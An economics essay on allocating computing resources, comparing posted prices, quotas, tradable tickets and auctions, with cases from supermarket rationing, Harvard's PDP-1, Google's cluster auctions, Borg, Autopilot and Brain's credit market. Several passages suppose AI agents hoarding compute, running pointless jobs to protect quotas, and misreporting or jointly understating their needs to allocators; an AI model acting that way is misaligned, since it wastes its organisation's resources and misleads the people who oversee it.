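The timing of hoarding can matter as much as its size. If the motive is strongest when compute is scarce, units buy extra in the weeks when it costs the organisation most. This lowers Δ by a further Cov(u, η)/b, where η is the allocator's error about the supply cost. With τ = 3, Δ falls from 1.125 to −0.375 if supply costs 1 more in the weeks when the motive is 3 stronger, and 1 less in the others.

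Shops also hoard when supplies run low. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) examines 73 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain that ordered from one distribution centre. When the centre's stock of a product was in its lowest tenth, the centre filled 36 percent of orders, compared with 95 percent at other times. A store's chance of ordering on a given day rose from 9.6 to 12.8 percent when stock was that low, and 60 of the 61 stores with enough data ordered more often. Brisk sales could produce the same pattern, since they empty the centre and also prompt new orders. But the paper also models the stores' ordering decisions, and estimates that these runs on the centre raised its measures of excess variability in shipments by 6 to 19 percent.

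The stores in that study belong to one company, and their managers' bonuses depend partly on whether their own stores run out of stock. An AI team with a deadline is in much the same position. It can't store chip-hours, but it can start jobs early or run low-value work to keep a reservation.

The hoarding motive can also vary with the unit's own needs, in which case Δ changes by −k·Cov(θ, u)/b². A motive that is strongest when the unit is busiest makes the price perform worse, because the unit already overreacts to its needs under a posted price. A motive that is strongest when needs are low helps. If it is 3 stronger than expected in low-need weeks and 3 weaker in high-need weeks, the unit buys 8.5 and 11.5 blocks, close to the ideal 8 and 12. Δ is then 5.6, higher than with no hoarding motive. An organisation shouldn't count on this pattern, but it shows that preventing every purchase that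 a unit's work doesn't justify can leave the organisation worse off.

### Charges that units do not fully feel

A team leader whose promotion depends on results may give little weight to an internal charge, and an AI agent trained only on task success may ignore it. If a unit counts only a fraction f of a charge P, it acts as if it had a hoarding motive of (1 − f)P.

An allocator that knows f, the fraction of each charge that the unit counts, can correct for it by raising the price. A unit that counts half of every charge will respond to a price of 40 as it should respond to 20. But a larger charge also magnifies any mistake about f. If the fraction is really 0.4 or 0.6, the unit acts as though the price were 16 or 24, which is the same as the τ = 4 case, where the quota does better. If the unit ignores charges altogether, a price of 20 gives the organisation an expected gain of 4.5, compared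 with 150 under the quota. A quota that the cluster's software enforces works whether or not the unit cares about money.

### Quotas set from requests

An allocator without good estimates may ask the units what they need. Suppose ten units each need 10 blocks and the cluster has 80. If the allocator scales all requests down in proportion, each unit gets 8 blocks when all ten ask honestly. A unit that asks for 13 while the others ask for 10 gets 10.1, and the others get 7.8. Once all ten learn to ask for 13, each gets 8 again and has a reason to ask for more.

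Retailers have long over-ordered scarce goods too. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* quotes a description of the practice from 1924, and *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) models it mathematically. In the model, identical retailers place orders with a manufacturer before it knows how much it will produce. If output falls short, the manufacturer divides it in proportion to the orders. In equilibrium, where no retailer would gain by changing its order alone, each retailer orders more than it would if supply were certain to be ample.

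Retailers in this model limit their orders because the manufacturer may have enough capacity to fill them all. A retailer that inflated its order would then receive the full amount and bear the cost of the surplus stock. A unit with a free quota bears no such cost, so nothing restrains its request. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that proportional sharing sometimes has no equilibrium. In those cases, a retailer can justify any order above what it wants.

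Such requests also mislead the allocator about how much compute to buy. Lee and colleagues judged that orders placed under threat of rationing carry "little or even negative" information. Retailers inflate their orders mainly when demand is rising, so orders swing more than sales do, and the swings grow when wholesalers inflate their orders too. The same could happen where a lead agent gathers other agents' requests for compute and submits its own request to cover them. If each of three levels adds 25 percent, the allocator receives requests for nearly twice the real need.

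Some sharing rules remove the gain from inflating requests. Under uniform allocation, each unit can have up to an equal share, and whatever some units leave unclaimed is divided equally among the rest. Suppose ten units share 80 blocks, and five want 4 each while the other five want 14 each. The first five get 4 each and the others get 12 each. A unit that wants 14 would still get 12 if it asked for 20. Cachon and Lariviere found that retailers order exactly what they want under this rule. Ranking the units and serving them in order has the same effect.

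However, a unit that honestly requests the compute it wants may still ask for more than its work needs. The distribution centre that Bray and colleagues studied filled orders one after another, so no store could gain by asking for more than it wanted. The stores ran down the centre's stock anyway, because they wanted the goods. Similarly, a unit with a hoarding motive will truthfully ask for its whole equal share, even if it has work for only half of it.

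In Cachon and Lariviere's *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), no rule that induces retailers to order truthfully also maximises their total profit. Uniform allocation, for instance, doesn't depend on how much a unit would lose without its thirteenth block. A supplier may also build more capacity under a rule that encourages inflated orders, and Cachon and Lariviere conclude that switching to a rule that induces truthful orders can leave everyone worse off. Inflated orders will make even the larger capacity look too small, so a long queue of requests is weak evidence that a company needs more chips.

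Lee and colleagues suggest allocating by past sales, as General Motors did with dealers when cars were short. For compute, this would mean basing next month's quota on last month's use. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, show that retailers respond by selling more when demand is low, to qualify for more goods later. Those extra sales earn the supplier money, but an organisation gains nothing when an AI unit runs pointless jobs in a quiet week to protect its quota. Cachon and Lariviere also point out that a retailer with a fixed share gains nothing by ordering or selling more than it otherwise would. Fixed compute quotas that ignore past use would likewise avoid the pointless jobs, but they couldn't adjust as units' needs change.

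Lee and colleagues also suggest telling buyers how much supply there is, so that they don't inflate orders for fear of an imaginary shortage. They admit that this won't resolve a real shortage. Judging by the Chinese stores, it could make a real shortage worse, since staff there saw the centre's stock on the order screen every morning and could tell when to rush to order. An allocator might do better to publish next month's capacity than a live count of free chips.

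A contract can also limit how much buyers may revise their forecasts. In one contract that Lee and colleagues describe, a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change it by up to 30 percent after four weeks and by up to 15 percent four weeks later, and the last figure becomes a binding order. A binding order for compute would have to charge units for chips they reserve but don't use, which would discourage the excessive requests that free quotas allow.

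Removing the incentive to exaggerate may not stop units from exaggerating their needs. ZLC, a logistics institute in Zaragoza, describes an experiment in which participants distorted their orders to some extent under every sharing rule, even where ordering honestly was the best strategy. Under proportional sharing, they thought they were gaining an advantage, but their own profits fell. It is unclear whether AI units would make the same mistake, though copies that learned from human negotiations might.

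### Which way units misreport

The allocator can ask units how much value they get from compute, instead of how much compute they need, and use the answers to set the quota or price. Weitzman noted that producers have reason to distort such information under both rules before the plan is set. The direction of the distortion depends on the rule. Suppose that in the one-unit example the allocator knows the slopes and accepts whatever starting value the unit reports for its work. The true starting value is 40.

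| Starting value the unit reports | Quota it receives | Value of its work under the quota | Price it faces | What it has left after paying the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 8 | 256 | 18 | 121 |
| 40 | 10 | 300 | 20 | 100 |
| 46 | 12 | 336 | 22 | 81 |

A unit that expects a quota does best to overstate the value of its work, because a higher reported value brings a higher quota. A unit that expects a price does best to understate that value, because the allocator will then set a lower price and the unit can still buy as much as it likes. Evan Kwerel proved the result for prices in 1977, in work on pollution. *Emissions Charge and Asymmetric Information* (Bulckaen, 1997) quotes him as saying that a firm that expects a pure charge on emissions never loses by reporting lower clean-up costs than it has. The clean-up cost is what a firm saves by being allowed to pollute, so it corresponds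 to the value of compute here.

Units that don't know how the allocator will use their answers have no clear strategy. In *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980) thought that firms in this position would probably exaggerate their costs. For AI units, that would mean exaggerating the value of compute.

A unit's incentive to understate its value depends on how much its report can move the price. If the supply cost is flat, the price equals that cost whatever the unit reports, so the unit gains nothing by understating. It also gains little when it is one of many units. With ten units, b = 2 and k = 0.5, a single unit that understates its value by 6 lowers the shared price by only about 0.4. Under quotas, a unit that overstates by 6 gains about 2.8 blocks. An allocator that relies on reports from many separate units will therefore get more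 accurate reports by setting a price than by setting quotas. But if the units are ten copies that all understate by 6, they lower the price by 4.3.

Bulckaen proposes requiring a firm that reports a low clean-up cost to emit as little as a firm with that cost would choose to. In the compute example, the unit would then understate its starting value by 7.5, because with any lower report it would lose more in work than it saved on the price. The organisation's gain would be 140.6 instead of 150. The method adds a binding amount to the price, so it gives up much of the freedom that made a price attractive.

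The allocator may also be able to check some claims. Munro (2016), in *Little Green Lies*, observes that a factory can't easily claim to be old if it has a new chimney and a recently installed processing unit. An allocator with access to job logs could likewise reject a claim that a small test suite needs a thousand chips. Munro shows that when only some lies are believable, it can be better to tolerate a few of them, because rewarding every type of firm for honesty may cost more than the lies do.

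Kwerel's own solution combines both rules. The regulator issues a limited number of tradable licences and offers to pay firms for any they hold and don't use. It calculates both the number and the payment from the firms' reports. If firms overstate their costs, the regulator issues more licences, which would lower their price, but it also raises the payment, and no firm will sell a licence for less than that. If firms understate their costs, the payment falls but licences become scarce. Each firm does best to tell the truth if the others do. Dasgupta and colleagues object that the scheme needs a competitive market with many firms, and that it becomes unwieldy if some firms' pollution does more harm than others'. The second objection wouldn't apply to chip-hours on identical machines, but a handful of large teams would be too few for a competitive market.

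Dasgupta and colleagues offer a scheme in which each participant does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. For compute, the allocator would charge each unit the whole supply cost minus the reported value of everyone else's work, apart from a constant that the unit can't influence. The value of the unit's work minus its charge then rises and falls exactly with the organisation's total gain, so the unit gains nothing by misreporting. This holds for a unit that cares only about its work and its charges. A unit that also has a hoarding motive of 5 does best to report a starting value of 45 instead of 40, and it receives 11.7 blocks when 10 would be right.

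## Auctions of a fixed supply at Harvard and Google

Under the scheme that Dasgupta and colleagues propose, the allocator cannot divide the supply until every unit has submitted a report. Tradable quotas, which are ration tickets that units can resell, do not require these reports. Weitzman preferred them when the supply is fixed and known, though he gave them only one sentence in a footnote. The many-unit example shows how much the trading is worth.

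Give each of n units a ticket for q blocks, the best fixed quota, and let them trade. Units with urgent work buy from units with less to do until one more block is worth the same to everyone. Write m for the average of the units' errors θᵢ. The market price settles at p + m, and unit i's use departs from its original quota by

dᵢ = (θᵢ − m)/b.

These departures add up to zero, so total use and the cost of supplying it stay the same. Only the value of the work changes, and it rises by the sum of (θᵢ − m)²/(2b) over all the units. On average, the sum of (θᵢ − m)² is (n − 1)(1 − ρ)σ², so

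**gain of tradable over fixed quotas = (n − 1)(1 − ρ)σ²/(2b).**

For ten units with b = 2, σ = 6 and independent needs, auctioning the fixed supply gains 81, or $8,100 a week. With k = 0.5, a posted price gains 67.5, and an allocator who knew every unit's needs and could also change the total would gain 83.6.

| Correlation of needs, ρ | Gain from tradable quotas | Gain from a posted price | Gain with full knowledge |
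|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 67.5 | 83.6 |
| 1/3 | 54 | 0 | 64.3 |
| 0.5 | 40.5 | −33.75 | 54.6 |
| 1 | 0 | −135 | 25.7 |

All the gains are over fixed quotas. Subtracting the tradable quota's gain from the posted price's gives

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ](b − nk)/(2b²),

so the posted price does better only if b exceeds nk. In the example b is 2 and nk is 5. Both rules move compute to the units with the best use for it, and they do so equally well. The difference is that total use also changes under the posted price. Ten extra blocks spread over ten units are only one each, so the units' combined value line falls with a slope of just b/n, and that is the slope to compare with k. A higher correlation makes the choice matter more but never reverses it.

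If the organisation could easily rent more chips, so that k was only 0.1, nk would be 1 and the gain from the posted price would be 85.5. Tickets suit a cluster that cannot grow before the next allocation.

Trading also works well when all the units share a hoarding motive. If every unit wants spare compute more than the allocator expected, they all offer more for tickets, so the market price rises but nobody's share changes. With hoarding motives added as before, the gain from trading over fixed quotas becomes (n − 1)[(1 − ρ)σ² − (1 − r)τ²]/(2b). When needs are independent, τ is 3 and every unit has the same motive, tradable quotas still gain 81, while the posted price does 11.25 worse than fixed quotas. When the motives are unrelated, tradable quotas gain 60.75 and the posted price gains 39.4. Ten copies of one model with the same hoarding motive would therefore do much less harm by trading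 tickets than by buying at a posted price.

This works only if the units care about money. If none do, they have no reason to sell, and the tickets stay where the allocator first put them. If only one unit ignores money, it will buy as many tickets as its budget allows.

The calculation also assumes that any block of compute can replace any other. Williams shows in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Suppose a company has a crowded cluster and a half-empty one. If teams can exchange a chip-hour in one for a chip-hour in the other, a trade may move work into the crowded cluster, where it delays everyone else. Separate tickets for each cluster, each with its own price, would avoid this.

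### When a posted price is too low

Suppose the ten units share a cluster of exactly 100 blocks and the allocator posts the usual price of 20. One week, eight units have high needs and want 13 blocks each, while two have low needs and want 7 each, for a total of 118. A price of 23.6 would bring demand down to 100. At that price, the high-need units would take 11.2 blocks each and the low-need units 5.2, and no other division of the 100 blocks would produce more value.

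At a price of 20, some units must get less than they want, and the loss depends on which ones. If the cluster serves units in order of arrival and two high-need units come last, one of them gets eight blocks and the other gets none. The work is then worth 161.6 less than under the best division, whereas fixed quotas of ten would have lost only 57.6. If the cluster cuts every request by 15 percent, the loss is 1.3, but that assumes the units asked for what they wanted, and proportional cuts give them a reason to ask for more. These figures exclude losses from waiting.

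Setting the price too high leaves machines idle, while setting it too low causes a shortage. *Rationed price controls and “prices versus quantities”* (Bennett, 2022) studies a price control under which the amount traded is the smaller of supply and demand. It finds that the best price is below the point where the expected supply and demand lines cross if supply is steeper than demand and the goods in a shortage go to the buyers who value them most. In an example where goods are rationed less efficiently, the best price is above that point. A cluster with fixed capacity has the steepest possible supply line, so its operator can err toward a low price if the scheduler reliably runs the most valuable jobs first, but has more reason to err toward a high price if it runs jobs in order of arrival.

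An auction avoids the guess, because the operator fixes the amount of compute and the bids determine the price.

### Harvard's returned currency

*A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) describes an auction for hours on Harvard's PDP-1 computer. Users bid for particular hours in advance with an internal currency called yen, and those with more important projects had more of it. A higher bid displaced a lower one. Prices rose and fell with demand, so a student with few yen could still buy time when hardly anyone else wanted the machine.

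Once an hour had passed, the yen that paid for it returned to the user, who could bid them again. Sutherland presented the auction as free of the periodic swings in use that often come with monthly budgets. Under those budgets, cautious users save for an emergency and then spend what is left in the last few days, so the machine is quiet early in the month and crowded at the end. Users had no reason to do this with yen, which could not pile up and didn't expire.

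But returning spent currency to users also makes it harder to compare one week's needs with another's. Suppose ten users have ten yen each, the machine offers 100 equally convenient hours a week, and yen spent in one week return for the next. Users gain nothing by holding back yen, so everyone spends all ten even when their last few hours are worth little to them. The price is one yen an hour and everyone gets ten hours, as under fixed quotas, so none of the gain of 81 from trading is realized. A user with urgent work cannot get more than ten hours unless somebody else has no use for the machine at all.

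Such an auction can still do better than quotas if some hours are more convenient than others. A user who needs the afternoon can pay three yen for one hour, while a user who doesn't mind working at night gets three hours for the same money. The auction would share out the total according to need only if users could save what they don't spend. If those savings expired, the rush at the end of the month could return. An allocator could instead let savings lose value slowly, so that users face no single deadline for spending them.

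*Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* similarly argues that when a scheduler divides a machine by fixed weights, no single set of weights will do if the value of tasks changes over time, and users who choose their own weights will always ask for the highest. The yen in the example above are such weights, though Sutherland's users couldn't award themselves more of them.

The size of each user's budget also affects how well an auction finds the most valuable work. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity* (1977), Weitzman found that prices are better at getting a scarce good to those who need it most when needs differ widely and incomes are fairly equal, and that rationing is better when needs are similar or incomes unequal. The gain from trading also shrinks as needs become more alike, because (1 − ρ)σ² falls. Inside an organisation, the allocator sets incomes.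 Harvard deliberately gave important projects more yen, which helps if their work is worth more, but a rich project can then outbid a poor one even in a week when the poor one has more valuable work.

### How Google's auction worked

In 2005, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues wrote in *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that projects using markets to allocate computing resources came back every few years, but that the approach had not caught on. A few years later, Google tried such a market with its own engineering teams, as Stokely, Winget and colleagues describe in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2009).

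Operators of large computing systems usually set quotas by hand, giving everyone an equal share or giving more to users they consider important. As systems grow, Stokely and colleagues argue, operators need to know too much to do this well, and some clusters run short while others have surpluses. Google's experiment gave each team budget dollars and let it buy, sell and trade quota with other teams and the company. The auction sold long-term rights to use set amounts of processing power, memory or disk in a particular cluster, and did not decide which job ran next. Each combination of resource and cluster had its own price.

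A team has little use for processors without memory and disk in the same place, so teams bid for bundles. A bid listed one or more bundles that the team would be equally happy with, and the most it would pay for any one of them. A team could also offer quota for sale and name the least it would accept. Teams could enter their needs in terms of Google's storage services, and the website converted them into processors, memory and disk.

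Before the bidding, Google set a reserve price for each resource, the price at which the auction would start. This was the resource's cost multiplied by a weight that rose with how heavily teams were using it. The weight was above one in overused clusters and one or less in underused ones. It rose faster at high use, so going from 80 to 99 percent raised the price much more than going from 15 to 40 percent. Google wanted teams to leave crowded clusters, but saw no point in moving them from one quiet cluster to another.

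A program then ran the auction as a rising clock:

1. The program started every price at its reserve.
2. A proxy (a piece of code standing in for the bidder) picked the cheapest of each team's bundles at those prices, or nothing if even that one cost more than the team's limit.
3. The program added up what the proxies wanted and subtracted what the sellers offered.
4. It raised the price of each resource that was still short. The increase was larger for a larger shortage, up to a maximum per step.
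5. It repeated the process until nothing was short.

Suppose a team will pay up to 1,000 budget dollars for a bundle in either of two clusters, and the bundle starts at 700 in cluster A and 900 in cluster B. The proxy bids on A. If other bidders push A's price up to 950 while B stays at 900, the proxy switches to B. If both prices pass 1,000, the team drops out.

The clock auction can also find the price that matches demand to supply in the week when ten units wanted 118 blocks and the cluster had 100. At a starting price of 18, the units ask for 128 blocks in total. They ask for 118 at 20 and 108 at 22, and the auction stops at 23.6, where demand falls to 100. The allocator does not need to know which eight units are busy.

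Google's program ran the auction repeatedly during the bidding period and showed teams the provisional prices, so they could change their bids before the final, binding run. Everyone who won a given resource in a given cluster paid the same price per unit, so a losing team could see how much more it would have needed to offer. Each team received either one of its bundles in full or nothing.

Google's auction therefore only approximated Weitzman's tickets. Because it did not split bundles, some quota could go unsold even when teams wanted it. In the simplest case, two teams each bid a dollar for the last unit, and under the strict rules both lose. Stokely and colleagues showed that the clock always stops if every participant only buys or only sells. If some do both in one bid, they found contrived examples in which it never stops. The clock stops at the first set of prices at which nothing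 is short, though another set may give a more valuable division. They chose this method because it was fast and gave everyone the same prices. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, even a slow program took only a few minutes.

### What Google's teams did

Google had run six auctions over several months when Stokely and colleagues wrote their paper. Before the auctions, it had charged a fixed price for each resource. Prices rose in the clusters where demand had exceeded supply, and a number of groups moved to less crowded ones. Most successful bids were for resources in underused clusters, and most successful offers to sell came from overused ones.

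Several large teams in the same crowded cluster sold their quota at the high price and moved. Others paid a large premium to keep growing there, although the same resources cost much less elsewhere. The engineering work needed to move a service varies from team to team. Without the market, the company would have had to decide who should move while knowing little about how much work each move would take. The auction used the teams' own knowledge of this, and such private knowledge gives trading its advantage over fixed quotas.

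The evidence that the auction itself caused the moves is weaker. The reserve prices already made crowded clusters expensive, and Stokely and colleagues say these prices strongly encouraged the pattern they saw. They also note that, with few bidders, the market turns into a set of fixed prices that differ between clusters. So a posted price for each cluster, based on how busy it was, might have moved many of the same teams. Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in the overall use of Google's machines, but they don't quantify them or estimate how much more the teams' work was worth.

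Bidders learned quickly: early bids stayed close to the old fixed prices, and later ones followed market prices. In three successive auctions, the median gap between a winner's limit and the price it paid or received fell from 0.92 percent to 0.25 and then 0.09 percent. The average gap was less steady, at 6, 21 and 2 percent, partly because some sellers named very low prices and relied on competition to raise them. The share of trades that went through ranged from 50 to 88 percent.

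A narrow gap means teams could predict the price well, but it also makes their bids less informative. A team whose work is worth three times the going price can bid just above that price and still expect to win. The company then learns the value of the last block it sold in a cluster, which is what it needs to decide whether to add a few machines there, but it learns much less about what it would lose if the cluster closed.

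Teams also began to look for ways to profit from price differences between auctions. The market itself therefore created a reason to hoard, since a team could buy quota just to resell it, and the machines might stand idle until it did. Stokely and colleagues write that this behaviour led Google to design stronger internal budgeting, partly to discourage hoarding and overestimating. The credits that Google later gave its AI researchers raise similar questions about how people use money they can spend only on compute.

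### Quota by priority in Borg

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google sold quota at different priority levels. Borg ran jobs in clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. A user's quota specified amounts of processing power, memory and disk at a given priority, typically for several months. Borg immediately rejected any new job that exceeded its owner's remaining quota.

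The priorities fell into four bands: monitoring, production, batch and best effort. Borg could kill a job in a lower band to free machines for one in a higher band, and quota in the higher bands cost more. Google sold no more production quota than its machines could supply, so a user who bought it could expect production jobs to run. Google set the price and availability of quota in each data centre through its capacity planning.

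Google encouraged users to buy only what they needed, but many bought more because they feared running short when their service gained users. Charging for quota didn't stop this, because a team that runs out of production quota during a surge may have to turn customers away, while a team that holds too much only pays a somewhat larger internal bill. Some of this spare quota was also a sensible reserve for the company, but many teams were separately insuring themselves against surges that would not all come at once.

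Verma and colleagues say that Google responded by selling more low-priority quota than it could honour. Every user had unlimited quota at the lowest priority. Borg would accept any number of these jobs, but a job might then wait indefinitely for a free machine. This is a very low posted price on a fixed supply, which causes a shortage. The damage was limited because production jobs went first, so only work that its owners had marked as unimportant had to wait.

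Borg also lent out machines that users had reserved but weren't using. Each job had a limit, the most that its tasks could use. Borg estimated actual use every few seconds. About five minutes after a task started, Borg began to lower the task's reservation from the limit towards its measured use plus a safety margin. If use rose, Borg quickly raised the reservation. Batch jobs could run in the space between the reservation and the limit. If the estimate was wrong, Borg slowed or killed those jobs and left production jobs alone. In a typical cluster, about 20 percent of all work ran on reclaimed resources.

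To see how wide the safety margin needed to be, Google narrowed it sharply in one live cluster for a week, then less sharply the next week. Slightly more tasks ran out of memory in those two weeks. Google judged that the extra capacity was worth the additional failures and adopted the second week's setting in other clusters. Google also ran important and unimportant work on the same machines, and Verma and colleagues estimate that separating the two would have required 20 to 30 percent more machines in the median cluster.

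Lending reduces the loss from hoarded compute but doesn't remove it. Suppose a team reserves three blocks that it doesn't use. Another production team would have got 20 of value from each, while batch jobs on the same blocks produce 8. The organisation then loses 12 per block instead of 20. The other production team can't use the borrowed blocks because Borg may kill jobs running on them at any moment. Production users who overstate their needs also still force the company to buy extra machines.

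Google later changed these arrangements. Tirmazi and colleagues (2020) compared records of Borg's workload from 2011 and 2019 and found that much of the work had moved from the free tier to the batch tier, where a separate scheduler queued jobs. In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) describe newer rules for lending out reserved capacity, which predict a whole machine's peak use instead of adding up predictions for each task. On the Google machines where they tried these rules, usable processor capacity was 10 to 16 percent higher than without any lending.

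### Limits set from measured use

By 2020 Google had another way to deal with inflated requests: it stopped relying on users to set the limits. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, explain that Google used both a price and a quota, charging teams for what they reserved, whether or not they used it, and counting every reservation against a quota. Both helped, but in practice they had "only limited effect" on over-reservation. The system may kill a task that exceeds its memory limit, and for most teams that risk far outweighed the savings from a tighter limit. Finding the right limit by hand also took effort.

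Autopilot sets each job's limits from that job's own history. The simpler version gives recent use more weight than older use, so a measurement of memory use counts half as much after 48 hours. It raises limits quickly when use goes up and lowers them slowly when use falls. A more elaborate version runs many such rules side by side and picks whichever would have worked best for that job in the past.

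Rzadca and colleagues took 5,000 jobs from each of four groups and measured their slack, the share of its memory limit that a job leaves unused even near its peak for the day.

| Who set the memory limit | Average slack |
|---|---|
| Users, with a limit that kills any task exceeding it | 60% |
| Users, with a limit enforced only when the machine runs short | 46% |
| Autopilot, simpler version | 31% |
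| Autopilot, version that picks among many rules | 23% |

Teams had chosen whether to use Autopilot for many of these jobs, and jobs with erratic needs may have stayed with manual limits, so part of the difference could come from the jobs themselves. A better comparison follows 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Their average slack fell from 75 percent in the month before the switch to 20 percent in the month after. Their reserved but unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. The sample includes only jobs that switched successfully, but Rzadca and colleagues say most attempts succeeded.

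The tighter limits did not cause more crashes. Among the 500 jobs, the number of days on which a job ran out of memory at least once fell from 348 to 48. This suggests that users' large reservations had not simply been a margin of safety. Many limits were too high, a few were too low, and hardly anyone updated them. In a sample of 10,000 jobs with manual limits, users made 334 changes in a month. Autopilot adjusted limits a few hundred times as often per job, though on most days it made no change to a given job.

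Much of what looks like hoarding may therefore be neglect. A higher price discourages a team that deliberately keeps spare compute, but it has little effect on a team that set a generous limit two years ago and forgot about it. A program that checks limits every few minutes can correct the forgotten ones. Frequent revision also makes the choice between a price and a quota less important, as Weitzman predicted. Google still needed time to get its program, Autopilot, adopted. It showed teams what Autopilot would have recommended for their jobs and moved many small jobs over automatically. By the time of the Autopilot paper, jobs under the program accounted for more than 48 percent of the resources used across the company's machines.

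Autopilot works because memory use is a good guide to memory needs. A mail server's use depends mainly on how many people are reading their mail, and giving it more memory doesn't make it use much more. But an AI agent with an open-ended task can use almost any number of tokens it gets, often without better results, as Bai and colleagues found. If a program raised an agent's token limit whenever the agent approached it, an agent stuck in a loop would end up with one of the highest limits in the company.

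## Google's AI labs: floating prices and allocation by priority

Most of Google's AI researchers could use far more chips than they have, so their past use is a poor guide to what they need. Google Brain, a research lab inside the company, gave researchers credits to spend on chips at a floating price. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London lab, and the combined lab has mostly allocated chips according to the company's priorities, above all to its Gemini models.

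### Credits at Google Brain

Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, two former Google researchers, describe Brain's system in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Each researcher received credits for buying chips, and the price moved with demand, as on a stock market. Brain's researchers pursued their own projects with little supervision, so Brain relied on the market for many of the decisions that managers make elsewhere. Goldie recalls that some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were on holiday or asleep.

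Two senior figures also remember the market. David Luan, who helped lead Brain before founding a start-up, calls it the "Brain Credit Marketplace" in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* (2024). Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, spoke of a marketplace for "compute quotas" in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* (2026).

The price floated, so it could rise until researchers wanted no more chips than were available. In this respect, Brain's market resembled the cluster auctions Google held for its engineering teams. Whether it did better than equal quotas depends on how much bids reflected the value of the work rather than the size of the bidder's budget.

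### Need and ability to pay

Weitzman worked out the condition in 1977, in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*. He considered goods such as food or medical care, which a society may want to give to the people who need them most, whatever their income. In his model, the supply is fixed and the government can't observe individual needs. It can give everyone the same ration, which ignores need, or let a market set the price. In the market, people with greater needs buy more, but so do richer people, because an extra dollar matters less to them.

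Inside an organisation, credits take the place of income. Let n units share a fixed supply of nq blocks. As before, unit i's marginal value is a + θᵢ − bx, and m is the average of the θᵢ. Suppose unit i bids wᵢ more for a block than the block is worth to the organisation, where wᵢ is positive if the unit has plenty of credits and negative if it is short of them. Adding the same amount to every wᵢ doesn't change how the blocks are divided, so let the wᵢ add up to zero.

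The best division gives unit i (θᵢ − m)/b blocks more than an equal share. The market gives it (θᵢ − m + wᵢ)/b more, so the market misses the best amount by wᵢ/b. Equal rations miss it by (θᵢ − m)/b. With the total fixed, misses of d blocks lose bd²/2 per unit, so the

**gain of a market over equal rations = sum of [(θᵢ − m)² − wᵢ²]/(2b).**

The market is better only if needs vary more from unit to unit than the amounts budgets add to or subtract from bids. If s² is the average of wᵢ², the market's expected gain is [(n − 1)(1 − ρ)σ² − ns²]/(2b). Weitzman measured loss by the squared distance from the ideal amount. But in his 1974 draft of *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, he measured it by lost benefit, as here, and reached the same condition.

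The next table applies the formula to the usual ten units, with b = 2 and σ = 6. Half of the units have large budgets and half have small ones.

| Effect of budgets on bids | Gain over equal rations, independent needs | Gain over equal rations, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 40.5 |
| 4 up or down | 41 | 0.5 |
| 6 up or down | −9 | −49.5 |

Weitzman also noted that a higher market price favours rationing, because differences in income then have more effect on what people buy. Unequal budgets therefore do more harm when chips are scarcer. In the example, suppose that rich units value each credit at 0.8 and poor units value it at 1.2. At a price of 20, this moves bids by 4 in either direction, and the market gains 41. If the organisation takes away 20 of the 100 blocks, the price rises to about 24, bids move by about 4.8, and the gain falls to about 23.

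An allocator can check the condition from purchase records if needs and budgets are unrelated. By Weitzman's test, the market does better if the variance in purchases among buyers with the same income is more than half the variance among all buyers. A lab could run the same test with credits in place of income.

### Equal credits and pooling

If an allocator gives everybody the same number of credits, and researchers can't save them or spend them on anything except compute, everyone ends up with an equal share, like the Harvard users with ten yen each. Someone with urgent work is short of credits and has to hold back on every bid, so wᵢ equals −(θᵢ − m) and the gain is zero.

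Dai and Goldie don't say whether Brain's researchers could save credits. If they couldn't, the market may have been useful because of the pooling Goldie describes, which moved credits to whoever had work for them that week. With ten researchers, independent needs and equal credits, pooling in pairs gains an average of 45 of the possible 81, and pooling in two groups of five gains 72. A few teams that pool their credits could therefore get most of the benefit of a full market, as long as members are honest with each other about whose work is urgent.

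Goldie remembers this as "a powerful way that you could bond together". It also depended on whom a researcher knew, so a newcomer with a good idea but no team had only their own credits.

### A job that needs twenty people's credits

Luan thinks Google lost its lead in language models because of Brain's market. OpenAI made its name among researchers with GPT-3, although Google had invented the model's underlying design and owned more chips. Under the credit system, Luan says, anyone who wanted to run a very large job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. He believes Google would have beaten OpenAI if it had given half of its TPUs (the AI chips that Google designs) to Noam Shazeer, a researcher who already wanted to build a model with a trillion parameters.

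In the example, suppose twenty researchers share 200 blocks, ten each, and one large job can't run with fewer than 100. A manager can order everyone to give up five blocks. The lost work is worth 125 per researcher, or 2,500 in total, so the order is worthwhile if the job is worth more than that.

With credits, the person proposing the job could ask everyone to give up half of their credits. This displaces the same work as an order would, but 19 colleagues have to agree. If each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all 19 agree is only about 14 percent. The proposer could instead look for nine colleagues willing to give up all their credits. That is easier to arrange, but it stops the work of ten people, including the proposer, and loses 3,000. A job worth 2,800 would then leave the organisation worse off, though it would have been worth doing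 by order.

Weitzman set aside cases like a job that needs a hundred blocks and is useless with fewer. For such a job, the allocator has to decide on the whole amount at once.

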